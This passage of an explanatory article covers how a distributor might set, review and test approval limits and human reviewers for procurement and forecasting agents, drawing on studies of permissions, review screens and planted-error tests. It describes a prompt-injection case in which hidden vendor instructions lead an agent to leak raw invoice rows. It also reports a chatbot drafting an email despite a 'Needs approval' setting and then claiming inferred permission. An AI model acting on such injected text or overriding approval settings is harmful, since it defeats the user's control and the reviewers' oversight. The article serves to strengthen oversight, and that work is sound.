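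The distributor's manager could make the same mistake by approving "any order from our usual supplier" while thinking only of cartons, if the supplier also sells forklift trucks.

The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so people were evidently adding rules faster than deleting them. Anthropic doesn't report how many users ever narrowed or removed a rule, but says 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

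Old rules can also take effect again. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Suppose the distributor raised its price ceiling to $25 during a shortage and later moved to new purchasing software with a $21 ceiling. If the new software failed and a buyer switched back to the old system for a day, the $25 ceiling would apply again.

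Programmers probably loosen their approval rules more readily than purchasing managers do. A coding agent's requests interrupt the same person who can turn them off, and adding a rule that does so takes seconds. A company can make its price ceilings harder to change, but that also makes it harder to lower a ceiling that is too high.

### Rules that leave the decision for later

Yan's experiment with a simulated day of actions shows another way a standing rule can achieve less than its owner expects. One group of participants approved or rejected every action, and a second wrote rules in advance. For a third group, an AI model looked at each action first and sent the doubtful ones to the participant.

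| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for a decision during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Yan recruited US residents through a testing service in early August 2026 and paid them $10 each. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule writers and the people who approved everything remained statistically significant.

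The rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but saved little time. The estimated saving was 13 seconds, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Yan expects the savings to grow on busier days, because people write the rules only once. That seems right for a company that places 300 orders a week.

The model in the third group worked well. It allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The participants then approved 46% of those seven. Blocking all ten would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three that the task required. For the distributor, this means that a good automatic check can still fail if the planner approves the orders it flags without reviewing them properly.

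Rule writers mostly chose "ask", even where a firm rule would not have stopped any useful work. For example, both actions that read private information were unrequested, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose a "never" rule for that category, which would have blocked both.

They couldn't have known that, because they were writing a general rule for a day they hadn't seen, much as the distributor's manager sets a ceiling before seeing the supplier's offers. Before the simulated day, Yan had also shown participants two examples from each category. Participants chose "ask" 80% of the time when they had answered the two examples differently and 82% of the time when their answers matched. Mixed feelings about the examples therefore don't explain the preference, and many people may just like to keep their options open.

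One simulated day can't show whether people would have corrected their rules after a bad week, and Yan leaves the upkeep of rules to future research. But one of Yan's suggestions would help the distributor now. Before someone sets a rule, the software could show typical actions the rule would cover and estimate how often it would require a decision. A manager might then learn that a proposed quantity check would have sent 390 of last quarter's 3,900 orders to a planner, and could look at a few of those orders before approving the check.

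### Permissions that are hard to take back

People can revise a permission only if the software lets them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for controlling agents, most of them from research papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

Two other systems update their rules from the user's choices but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates. Michael and Roesner object that such systems rely on the assumption that one decision will suit all future circumstances. If a planner approved several very large orders in December, such a system might change its rules to allow very large orders, and nobody could undo the change in January.

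Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June. These generally did better, because most let users change their settings over time. One exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Once it had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user returned.

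A setting may also fail to do what its name suggests. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" option was selected. When the researchers asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The companies may have changed these products since. Even so, after lowering a ceiling from $21 to $19, the distributor should submit a test order at $20 and check that the program stops it.

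### How often manufacturers review their settings

For decades, supply planners have been able to change settings such as safety-stock levels in their software. But in a survey of 84 Swedish manufacturers in 2000, Jonsson and Mattsson found that most reviewed their planning parameters less than once a year. The manufacturers usually set these parameters by judgement and experience.

*A longitudinal study of material planning applications in manufacturing companies* (Jonsson and Mattsson, 2006) compared surveys from 1993, 1999 and 2005. Companies ran their planning more often over time, typically every day by 2005, but still reviewed the parameters relatively seldom. A company that plans every working day and reviews its safety stocks once a year uses each setting about 250 times between reviews. Linking the planning software to agents could raise that number.

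These surveys are old and cover one country, and the 1993 data were collected differently. More recently, Ahmed and Bergqvist (2022), in *Business Intelligence Analytics of the Inbound Materials Inventory's Planning Methods*, studied a Swedish automotive technology supplier that still set and updated its parameters by hand, based on experience or agreements with suppliers. They recommend regular reviews, with more frequent updates or more stock for items whose weekly use varies a lot.

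A stale setting may go unnoticed. Suppose the standard deviation of demand for the distributor's product rises from 200 to 500, but the program keeps using 200. It orders 1,086 cartons when the best order is about 1,215. The mistake costs about $113 a week on average, which is easy to miss among the normal variation in sales. The same mistake on all 300 products would cost about $34,000 a week.

#### Whether more frequent reviews pay off

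In the 2000 survey, companies that were satisfied with their planning methods reviewed their parameters more often than the others. *Inventory management practices and their implications on perceived planning performance*, a later paper by Jonsson and Mattsson, also links performance to how companies set safety stocks and lead times and how often they review them. Both findings rely on companies' own opinions of their planning. Well-run companies may be better at everything, including reviewing parameters, in which case more frequent reviews wouldn't make a badly run company well run.

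By contrast, *Advanced material planning performance* (Jonsson and Mattsson, 2016) found no direct benefit to inventory performance from using analytical methods to set order quantities and safety stocks. Managing automatic order release, the step at which software turns a planned order into a real one, did seem relatively important. That is roughly the step at which the distributor's forecast triggers the procurement agent. This finding is a reason to spend some of the review time on the triggers and checks, rather than all of it on making the safety-stock figure more precise.

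### When people's changes help

A review is useful only if the reviewer improves the setting or the order. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants' overrides of a data-driven decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77%.

If overrides cost the distributor the same share of its expected weekly profit of about $10,700, it would lose about $617 a week, or $32,000 a year. In the earlier example, bad orders cost it about $3,600 a year. The two businesses are too different for $32,000 to be a prediction, but letting planners change any order could cost more than the errors it is meant to prevent.

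The merchants did raise profitability for products in their growth stage, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because past sales are a poor guide to a product that is just taking off, while a merchant may have heard about it from customers. If the same pattern holds for the distributor, its planners should have more freedom to change orders for a product launched last month than for cartons that have sold at a steady rate for years.

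George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) concludes from the experiment that the retailer should collect what its buyers know and let the algorithm use it. The buyers might choose the products and let the algorithm divide the stock among the stores.

The distributor could apply the same idea to the misread bulk sale. The planner would mark the 600 extra cartons as a one-off sale, and the program would remove them from the sales history, return the mean forecast to 1,000 and calculate the order of 1,086 itself. If the planner only typed 1,086 over 1,686, the bulk sale would stay in the data and could distort the next forecast too.

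Baek and colleagues' classroom experiment showed that people's changes don't always make things worse, and the right comparison can help people improve their own decisions. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes an experiment at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. The researchers modelled each salesperson's past pricing and showed the salespeople the price their own model produced. They could adjust their price or keep it. Profit on those quotes was 11% higher than in a control group, even though the models lacked some of the information the salespeople had.

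The researchers attribute much of the models' advantage to consistency, because a salesperson's pricing can vary from one time to the next. A manager's ceilings might vary too. If the distributor's manager has always matched the ceiling to the best rival quote and now wants $22.50 when that quote is $22, the software could flag the difference. The manager may have a good reason for the extra 50 cents, such as more reliable deliveries, but should have to write it down.

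### A procedure for revising limits

Based on these findings, the distributor can give each limit a named owner, an expiry date, and a list of events that force an early review. It can also compare results with and without each human change. None of the studies tested this whole routine.

#### Owners and expiry dates

Each limit needs a short record that a different person could use to judge whether it still makes sense.

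| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit | $21 a carton |
| Basis | A rival supplier quoted $21 on 1 September |
| Owner | The buyer for packaging, with a named deputy |
| Expiry | 29 September |
| Review early if | The rival's quote changes by more than 3% |
| Last change | Raised from $20.50 because the rival raised its price |

The basis for a limit is the most useful entry and probably the easiest to leave out. Without it, a new buyer sees only "$21" and can't tell whether the number came from a quote, a budget or a guess. The owner should be someone who can get fresh evidence about that number, so a buyer might own the price ceiling and a planner the quantity limit. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the limit should expire immediately.

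When a limit expires, each order normally goes to a buyer, but when a temporary increase expires, the limit should automatically return to its earlier value. If the manager raises the ceiling to $25 for a two-week shortage, people are unlikely to remember to lower it afterwards.

More frequent reviews cost little in this example. Reviewing the 12 sets of limits costs $360, so reviewing them every four weeks instead of every 13 adds nine reviews and $3,240 a year. If a rival cut its price to $19 just after a review, the distributor could overpay by up to $19,548 more on a single product under the 13-week schedule than under the four-week one. The difference would usually be smaller, because the price could fall at any time and the agent might negotiate a good price anyway. Still, one such case every few years could pay for the extra reviews.

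That calculation holds only if somebody reviews the limits. An owner who clicks "renew" 12 times every four weeks without checking them only adds work. The software should require the owner to enter the new basis for each limit before renewing it. If the latest rival quote on file dates from the previous review, the owner hasn't learned anything new about the price.

#### Events that force an early review

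Certain events should trigger a review before the expiry date, because the market can change the day after a renewal. Claude Code has a simple version of this rule. If its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

The distributor could similarly review a price ceiling after three failed negotiations in a row. But this would reveal only a ceiling that is too low, so it also needs a review trigger that doesn't depend on its own deals, such as a change of more than 3% in the rival's quote.

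For forecasts, the natural event to track is a miss, when demand falls outside the 95% forecast interval. If the forecast is right, this happens in about one week in 20. If the standard deviation has risen to 500 but the program still uses 200, it happens in about 43% of weeks. The next table compares two rules for the distributor's 300 products, assuming that misses in different weeks are independent.

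| Review the forecast after | False alarms in an eight-week period | Chance of noticing the rise to 500 within eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two misses in eight weeks | 17 of 300 products | 92% |
| Three misses in eight weeks | 2 of 300 products | 75% |

The stricter rule is probably better for ordinary products because it leaves the planners time to look into each case. For a product with very high sales, the distributor might prefer the first rule. The misread bulk sale would produce two misses in two weeks, when demand jumped to 1,600 and when it fell back to 1,000. By then the distributor would already have bought the surplus cartons, so this review can fix only later forecasts, and the comparison with the eight-week median has to catch the order itself.

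A new version of either agent should also trigger a review. A ceiling that worked well with an agent that usually settled near $19.25 may be too high for one that accepts the first price below $21.

#### Comparing results with and without the change

Whenever a planner changes an order, the program should save the original and changed quantities. After the week ends, it can calculate the profit from each. The following invented quarter shows what the distributor might find.

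| Week | Program's order | Planner's order | Planner's reason | Demand | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,086 | 1,150 | The order looked low | 980 | −$384 |
| 5 | 1,686 | 1,086 | One customer bought 600 extra cartons | 1,000 | +$3,600 |
| 7 | 1,086 | 1,000 | Expected a quiet week | 1,120 | −$1,032 |
| 9 | 1,086 | 1,200 | Sales seemed to be picking up | 1,040 | −$684 |
| 12 | 1,086 | 1,300 | A promotion was missing from the calendar | 1,350 | +$2,568 |

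The planner's changes earned $4,068 in total. The two based on a specific fact earned $6,168, and the three based on an impression lost $2,100. If the same pattern appeared across many products, the distributor could accept only changes based on a fact that someone can check.

Five changes are far too few to establish such a pattern. The average gain is $814 per change, with a standard error (a measure of how much an average can vary by chance) of about $950. With 300 products, the distributor would collect enough cases much sooner. It should keep the results for new and established products separate, because the merchants in the car-parts experiment improved results for one kind and worsened them for the other.

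Comparing average profit in weeks with and without a change would be misleading, because planners tend to step in when something unusual is happening. Comparing two quantities for the same week avoids this problem, but it requires a record of what customers asked for, not only what they bought. In week 7, the distributor sold all 1,000 cartons, and sales figures alone wouldn't show that customers wanted another 120.

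Price ceilings are harder to assess. If the manager raises a ceiling from $21 to $22, nobody can calculate what the supplier would have accepted under the old one. The distributor would need an experiment, such as raising the ceilings by 5% for 150 randomly chosen products and leaving the other 150 unchanged. Companies do run such tests during normal business. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure how the managers' interventions affected the company's results.

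The distributor should include failed negotiations in the comparison. A very low ceiling lets only the cheapest deals through, which can make the agent look like an excellent bargainer even though a buyer has to find the remaining cartons elsewhere at a higher price. The distributor should therefore measure the average cost of all the cartons it needed, whoever bought them.

Even with 300 products, small effects would be hard to detect. If the change in cost varies between products with a standard deviation of 50 cents a carton, a difference of less than about 12 cents between the two groups could easily be due to chance. A difference of five cents would be worth about $16,000 a week across all the products, so it may be worth running the test for a whole quarter.

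The experiment can also change how people behave. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, caution that current experiments on decision tools rely on simplifying assumptions about how people make decisions. If the distributor randomly ignored half of its planners' corrections, the planners might stop checking orders carefully, and the test would understate the value of their work. The distributor can avoid this by randomising only the price ceilings and applying every quantity correction that passes its checks. It doesn't need to randomise the quantity corrections because it can calculate afterwards what would have happened without them.

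## Designing the approval request and testing the reviewers

A planner who receives a flagged order may have only the approval request to go on. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the design of that request matters by having people judge an agent's proposed actions on one of four screens.

### Four screens for the same kind of decision

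In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by finding out where the contents came from. The distributor's order for 1,686 cartons is similar, because the supplier and price are fine and the mistake happened several steps earlier.

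The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total) on tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or procurement. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
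| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | All of that, the user's instructions and every earlier event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked summary | The same facts as the log, with a statement of the action's overall effect and links to the events behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

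Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The linked summary reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 percentage points compared with the log, but this could be chance. After adjusting for differences such as the task and the length of the workflow, Hossain and colleagues estimate the change at −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the summary might have reduced unsafe approvals a lot or slightly increased them. They did not publish an analysis plan before the study, and they call the results exploratory.

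Reviewers also approved fewer legitimate actions as the screens became more detailed. When good and bad actions are equally common, this loss is small compared with the number of additional bad actions stopped. But if 2% of the distributor's orders are bad and its planners behave like these volunteers, replacing the conventional prompt with the linked summary would stop about six more bad orders and block about 57 more good ones for every 1,000 orders. Among flagged orders, where one in six is bad, the additional bad orders stopped and good orders blocked would be roughly equal in number. This is another reason to send planners only the unusual orders.

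Planners may also miss more errors than the volunteers did because errors are rarer at work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Judging an order is a different task, but rarity probably affects it too.

The linked summary did not help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and the same number with the summary. The false forecast is also part of a chain, which runs from one customer's purchase to the weekly sales total, the forecast and the order. The distributor's request should therefore show each step instead of compressing the chain into one sentence.

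### Two requests for the false forecast

The distributor's approval request would be better if it included the product, the usual quantity and recent sales. If it showed only "Approve order for $33,720?" and buttons to approve or reject, the planner would have to look up that information before knowing whether anything was wrong.

| Field | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Order | 1,686 cartons at $20 from the usual supplier, $33,720 in total |
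| Change from last week | 600 cartons more than last week's order of 1,086 |
| Cause | Sales rose from 1,000 to 1,600, and the forecast for next week rose to 1,600. One customer bought 600 cartons. The calendar shows no promotion. |
| Baseline forecast | 1,000 cartons, the median of the last eight weeks |
| Loss if wrong | $3,600 if you order 1,686 and demand is 1,000. $5,652 if you order 1,086 and demand is 1,600. |
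| Limits in force | Version 7. Orders above 1,300 cartons or $30,000 need a planner. The price ceiling is $21. |
| Deadline | Thursday at 16:00. If nobody answers, the program orders 1,000 cartons. |
| Choices | Approve, change the quantity, or reject |

The change from last week gives the planner a reason to look more closely, since 1,686 may not seem unusual to someone responsible for 300 products. The cause shows where the extra cartons came from and links to the customer's order and the promotions calendar. The planner can then call the customer to ask whether the purchase will happen again.

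The baseline gives the planner a number that the forecasting agent did not produce. The request has to show both possible losses, because a planner who saw only the $3,600 loss might cut every large order.

The limits explain why the order needs a planner, but the request should not add a reassuring line such as "all other checks passed". Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%), even though they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

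Ordinary code, not the procurement agent, should fill in the fields from the company's records, because the agent might describe the cause as "growing demand". The system that Hossain and colleagues built records what an agent does and never relies on the agent's account. In a separate test with 120 harmful actions, it identified 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. The distributor's request should also show where information is missing. For example, if the program can't reach the customer records, it should note that in the cause field, because a planner may otherwise assume that it found nothing unusual.

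### When a good summary discourages checking

The detailed request could make matters worse if one of its fields is wrong. Suppose the program confuses two customers and reports that the 600 cartons went to a new customer with a standing weekly order. The planner would probably approve 1,686 cartons with more confidence than if the request had shown only the price. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that a future study should test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries.

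Some evidence suggests that a clearer display can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent that answers questions. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display. The sample was very small, but a company that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the redesign a success.

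When participants in these studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In an earlier round of testing, a participant believed an agent that reported adding three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. The distributor's request should therefore leave out statements such as "the forecast is based on two years of sales data". The false forecast could also be based on two years of data, and the planner learns nothing about next week from the statement.

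One possible remedy, recommended by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence it. The distributor's planner could look at recent sales and the promotions calendar, enter 1,100 cartons, and only then see the proposed 1,686. A gap that large would be hard to overlook. This would take perhaps a minute for each flagged order, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike tools that make them less reliant on the AI.

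### What the reviewer needs

#### Time and authority

Even a good request does little for a planner who has 30 seconds to read it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the result doesn't prove that longer reviews catch more errors, but it makes a review of a few seconds look unrealistic. If the number of flagged orders doubles in December, the distributor should find a second planner rather than cut the review time for each order from ten minutes to five.

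*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls for reviewers to have a manageable caseload, proper training, independence, and enough authority to challenge the AI's decisions. It also tells companies to log each decision that a reviewer overrides and the reason. The ICO updated its draft guidance on automated decisions in March. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the draft requires a reviewer to see the decision while it can still change, be able to alter it, understand the system and consider the relevant data. The draft covers decisions that significantly affect a person (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026), but its conditions are a sensible standard for reviewing orders too.

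For the distributor, authority means the planner can refuse an order without first persuading the sales manager. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the outputs they approve, and that companies remove targets that discourage careful checking. A planner whose bonus depends only on never running out of stock has a good reason to approve 1,686 cartons, while one whose bonus depends only on having little stock left over may cut orders for real promotions.

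#### Editing and rejecting

The planner also needs to know what each button does. LangChain's toolkit offers four responses: approve, edit, reject with feedback, and respond with a message. The last is for answering the agent's questions. The *Human in the loop* documentation advises against using it to refuse an action, because the agent receives the message as a successful result. If the planner used it to write "far too many", the program wouldn't place the order, but the agent might carry on as if it had.

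A large edit may also cause the model to reassess its approach and run the tool several times, according to a Korean translation of LangChain's documentation by rudaks (2025). For example, after the planner reduces the order from 1,686 cartons to 1,086, the agent might try to order the other 600 separately. If each approval covers only one exact order, the ordering system will refuse the extra order.

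#### When nobody answers

Some toolkits can settle an unanswered request automatically. With Agno's *Timeout* feature, for example, the developer sets a deadline and a policy that the workflow follows when the deadline passes. The distributor's manager should choose that policy, which here is to place the fallback order of 1,000 cartons.

Before using the fallback, the program should send the request to a deputy, perhaps halfway to the deadline. The deputy needs the same evidence as the planner. AWS recommends showing it in the same secure interface where the reviewer approves or denies the action, and highlighting the main factors in the decision. The program should log a timeout as a timeout rather than an approval, so that an auditor doesn't think somebody read the request.

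### Testing whether the review is real

The distributor's software can easily report how many orders a planner approves and how long each decision takes. But a planner who cuts five bad orders, saving $18,000, has the same approval rate as one who cuts five good orders, which costs $28,260 if the extra demand was real.

Decision time is a little more informative, but it can mislead in both directions. Programmers who fixed the hidden defects took longer, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were quicker with the linked summary than with the log and approved fewer unsafe actions. The recorded time may also include a planner's lunch break. Counting clicks and keystrokes wouldn't help, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a defect and 43% when they missed it. Asking planners how confident they are wouldn't help much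 either. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for trends, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to suit the measure. Planners who learn that the company is timing them can wait before clicking. A sudden fall in review time is a good reason to test the reviewers, but timing data can't replace the test.

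#### Planting known errors

A direct test is to mix some deliberately wrong orders with the real ones and count how many the planners correct. Many airports do something similar with X-ray machines that project images of weapons or bombs onto pictures of real luggage and record whether the security officer notices. At one European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers caught 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

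Planners will probably catch fewer errors than that, because a bad order is less distinctive than a gun. In *EduPanel* (2026), which may be a closer comparison, experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They also often noticed a problem without changing their own rating. The distributor should therefore plant errors of different sizes, and count an error as caught only if the planner changes or rejects the order, since a comment alone doesn't stop the purchase.

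Suppose the distributor plants 50 bad orders over ten weeks and its planners catch seven. The estimated detection rate is 7/50, or 14%, but another 50 orders might well give a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.14 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 7% to 26%.

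An estimated detection rate of between 7% and 26% is precise enough for some decisions. One in six flagged orders is bad and each bad order loses $3,600, so reviewing a flagged order prevents an average loss of $42 at a detection rate of 7% and $156 at 26%. Both are well above the $10 cost of the planner's time. But if the planners reviewed all 300 orders, of which 2% are bad, each review would prevent an average loss of between $5 and $19, so the test can't show whether reviewing every order is worth the cost. Even if the planners caught 28 of 200 planted errors, which would narrow the interval to between 10% and 20%, the answer would still be unclear.

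The interval also assumes that the 50 results are independent. If five planners received ten planted orders each and one planner made all seven catches, the 14% average would not match any planner's detection rate. Ten orders are too few to judge an individual, since a planner who catches one of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. A low score is a better reason to improve the request or the training than to discipline someone.

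The distributor also has to measure wrongly cut orders, and its weekly comparison of the planners' changes with actual demand already does this. If its planners matched the experts in *EduPanel*, they would catch 44% of the five bad orders each week and save $7,920, but they would also cut 10% of the 25 good ones. If those were all as large as the order for 1,686 cartons and demand really was 1,600, the cuts would cost $14,130, and the review would lose money. If the planners caught only 14% of the bad orders, the review would lose money unless they cut fewer than 2% of the good ones.

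#### How the test changes the reviewers

Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search 250 images for a letter T that appeared in 10% of them. Students found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T and showed students the answer after each of those. The extra images raised the share with a T to 25%. Feedback alone did not explain the benefit, and Becker and colleagues conclude that people searched better because targets seemed more common.

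The improvement depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. If the distributor plants only inflated forecasts, its planners may get better at noticing those but still miss an order in the wrong units. The distributor should vary the errors, for example by including a duplicate order or a promotion that has already ended.

The benefit may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that planting a few errors every week would work better than running one large test each year. For the same reason, the 14% detection rate measured during a test may be higher than the rate after it ends.

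#### Keeping planted orders away from suppliers

If reviewers detect only 14% of planted orders, they will approve most of them, so the distributor must make sure no planted order reaches a supplier. If the planted order for 1,686 cartons went out in addition to the week's correct order, the distributor would lose more than $10,000 clearing the surplus at $14 a carton.

The program can copy a purchase whose real order has already passed the checks, change the forecast and quantity in the copy, and send it to the planner. The real order goes ahead as usual. A label hidden from the planner marks the copy as a test. The adapter that places the orders must reject anything with that label, even if the planner has edited and approved it. The label must also turn off the timeout rule, or an unanswered test would cause a real order for 1,000 cartons.

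A second safeguard should work even if the label gets lost. Auditors sometimes set up a dummy supplier account in a client's live accounting system and process test data through it, according to *Specific Aspects of Auditing in a Computer-Based Environment*, from the training company Gaodun. This shows them how the live system behaves, which a separate test run can't guarantee. The distributor could link each planted order to a dummy account that has no working connection to a supplier, but show the planner the usual supplier's name. It should send a few test orders through this route before involving the planners.

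The company must also keep the tests out of its other records. Otherwise, a planted order for $33,720 could use up the week's spending limit and block a real purchase, or the 600 invented cartons could enter the sales history and distort the next forecast.

The tests have to look realistic too. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that 34% of the projected threats had visible flaws or appeared in implausible places, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Security officers may then learn to recognise the fakes instead of the weapons. A planner could likewise learn to spot planted orders if every one arrived on Friday afternoon or had a broken link to the customer's record.

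A careful planner is more likely to call the supplier or the customer about a test order if it is realistic. The distributor should tell its planners in advance that some requests will be tests, and have them contact a named colleague before calling anyone outside the company. That colleague can check the list of test orders, end the test and record the error as caught.
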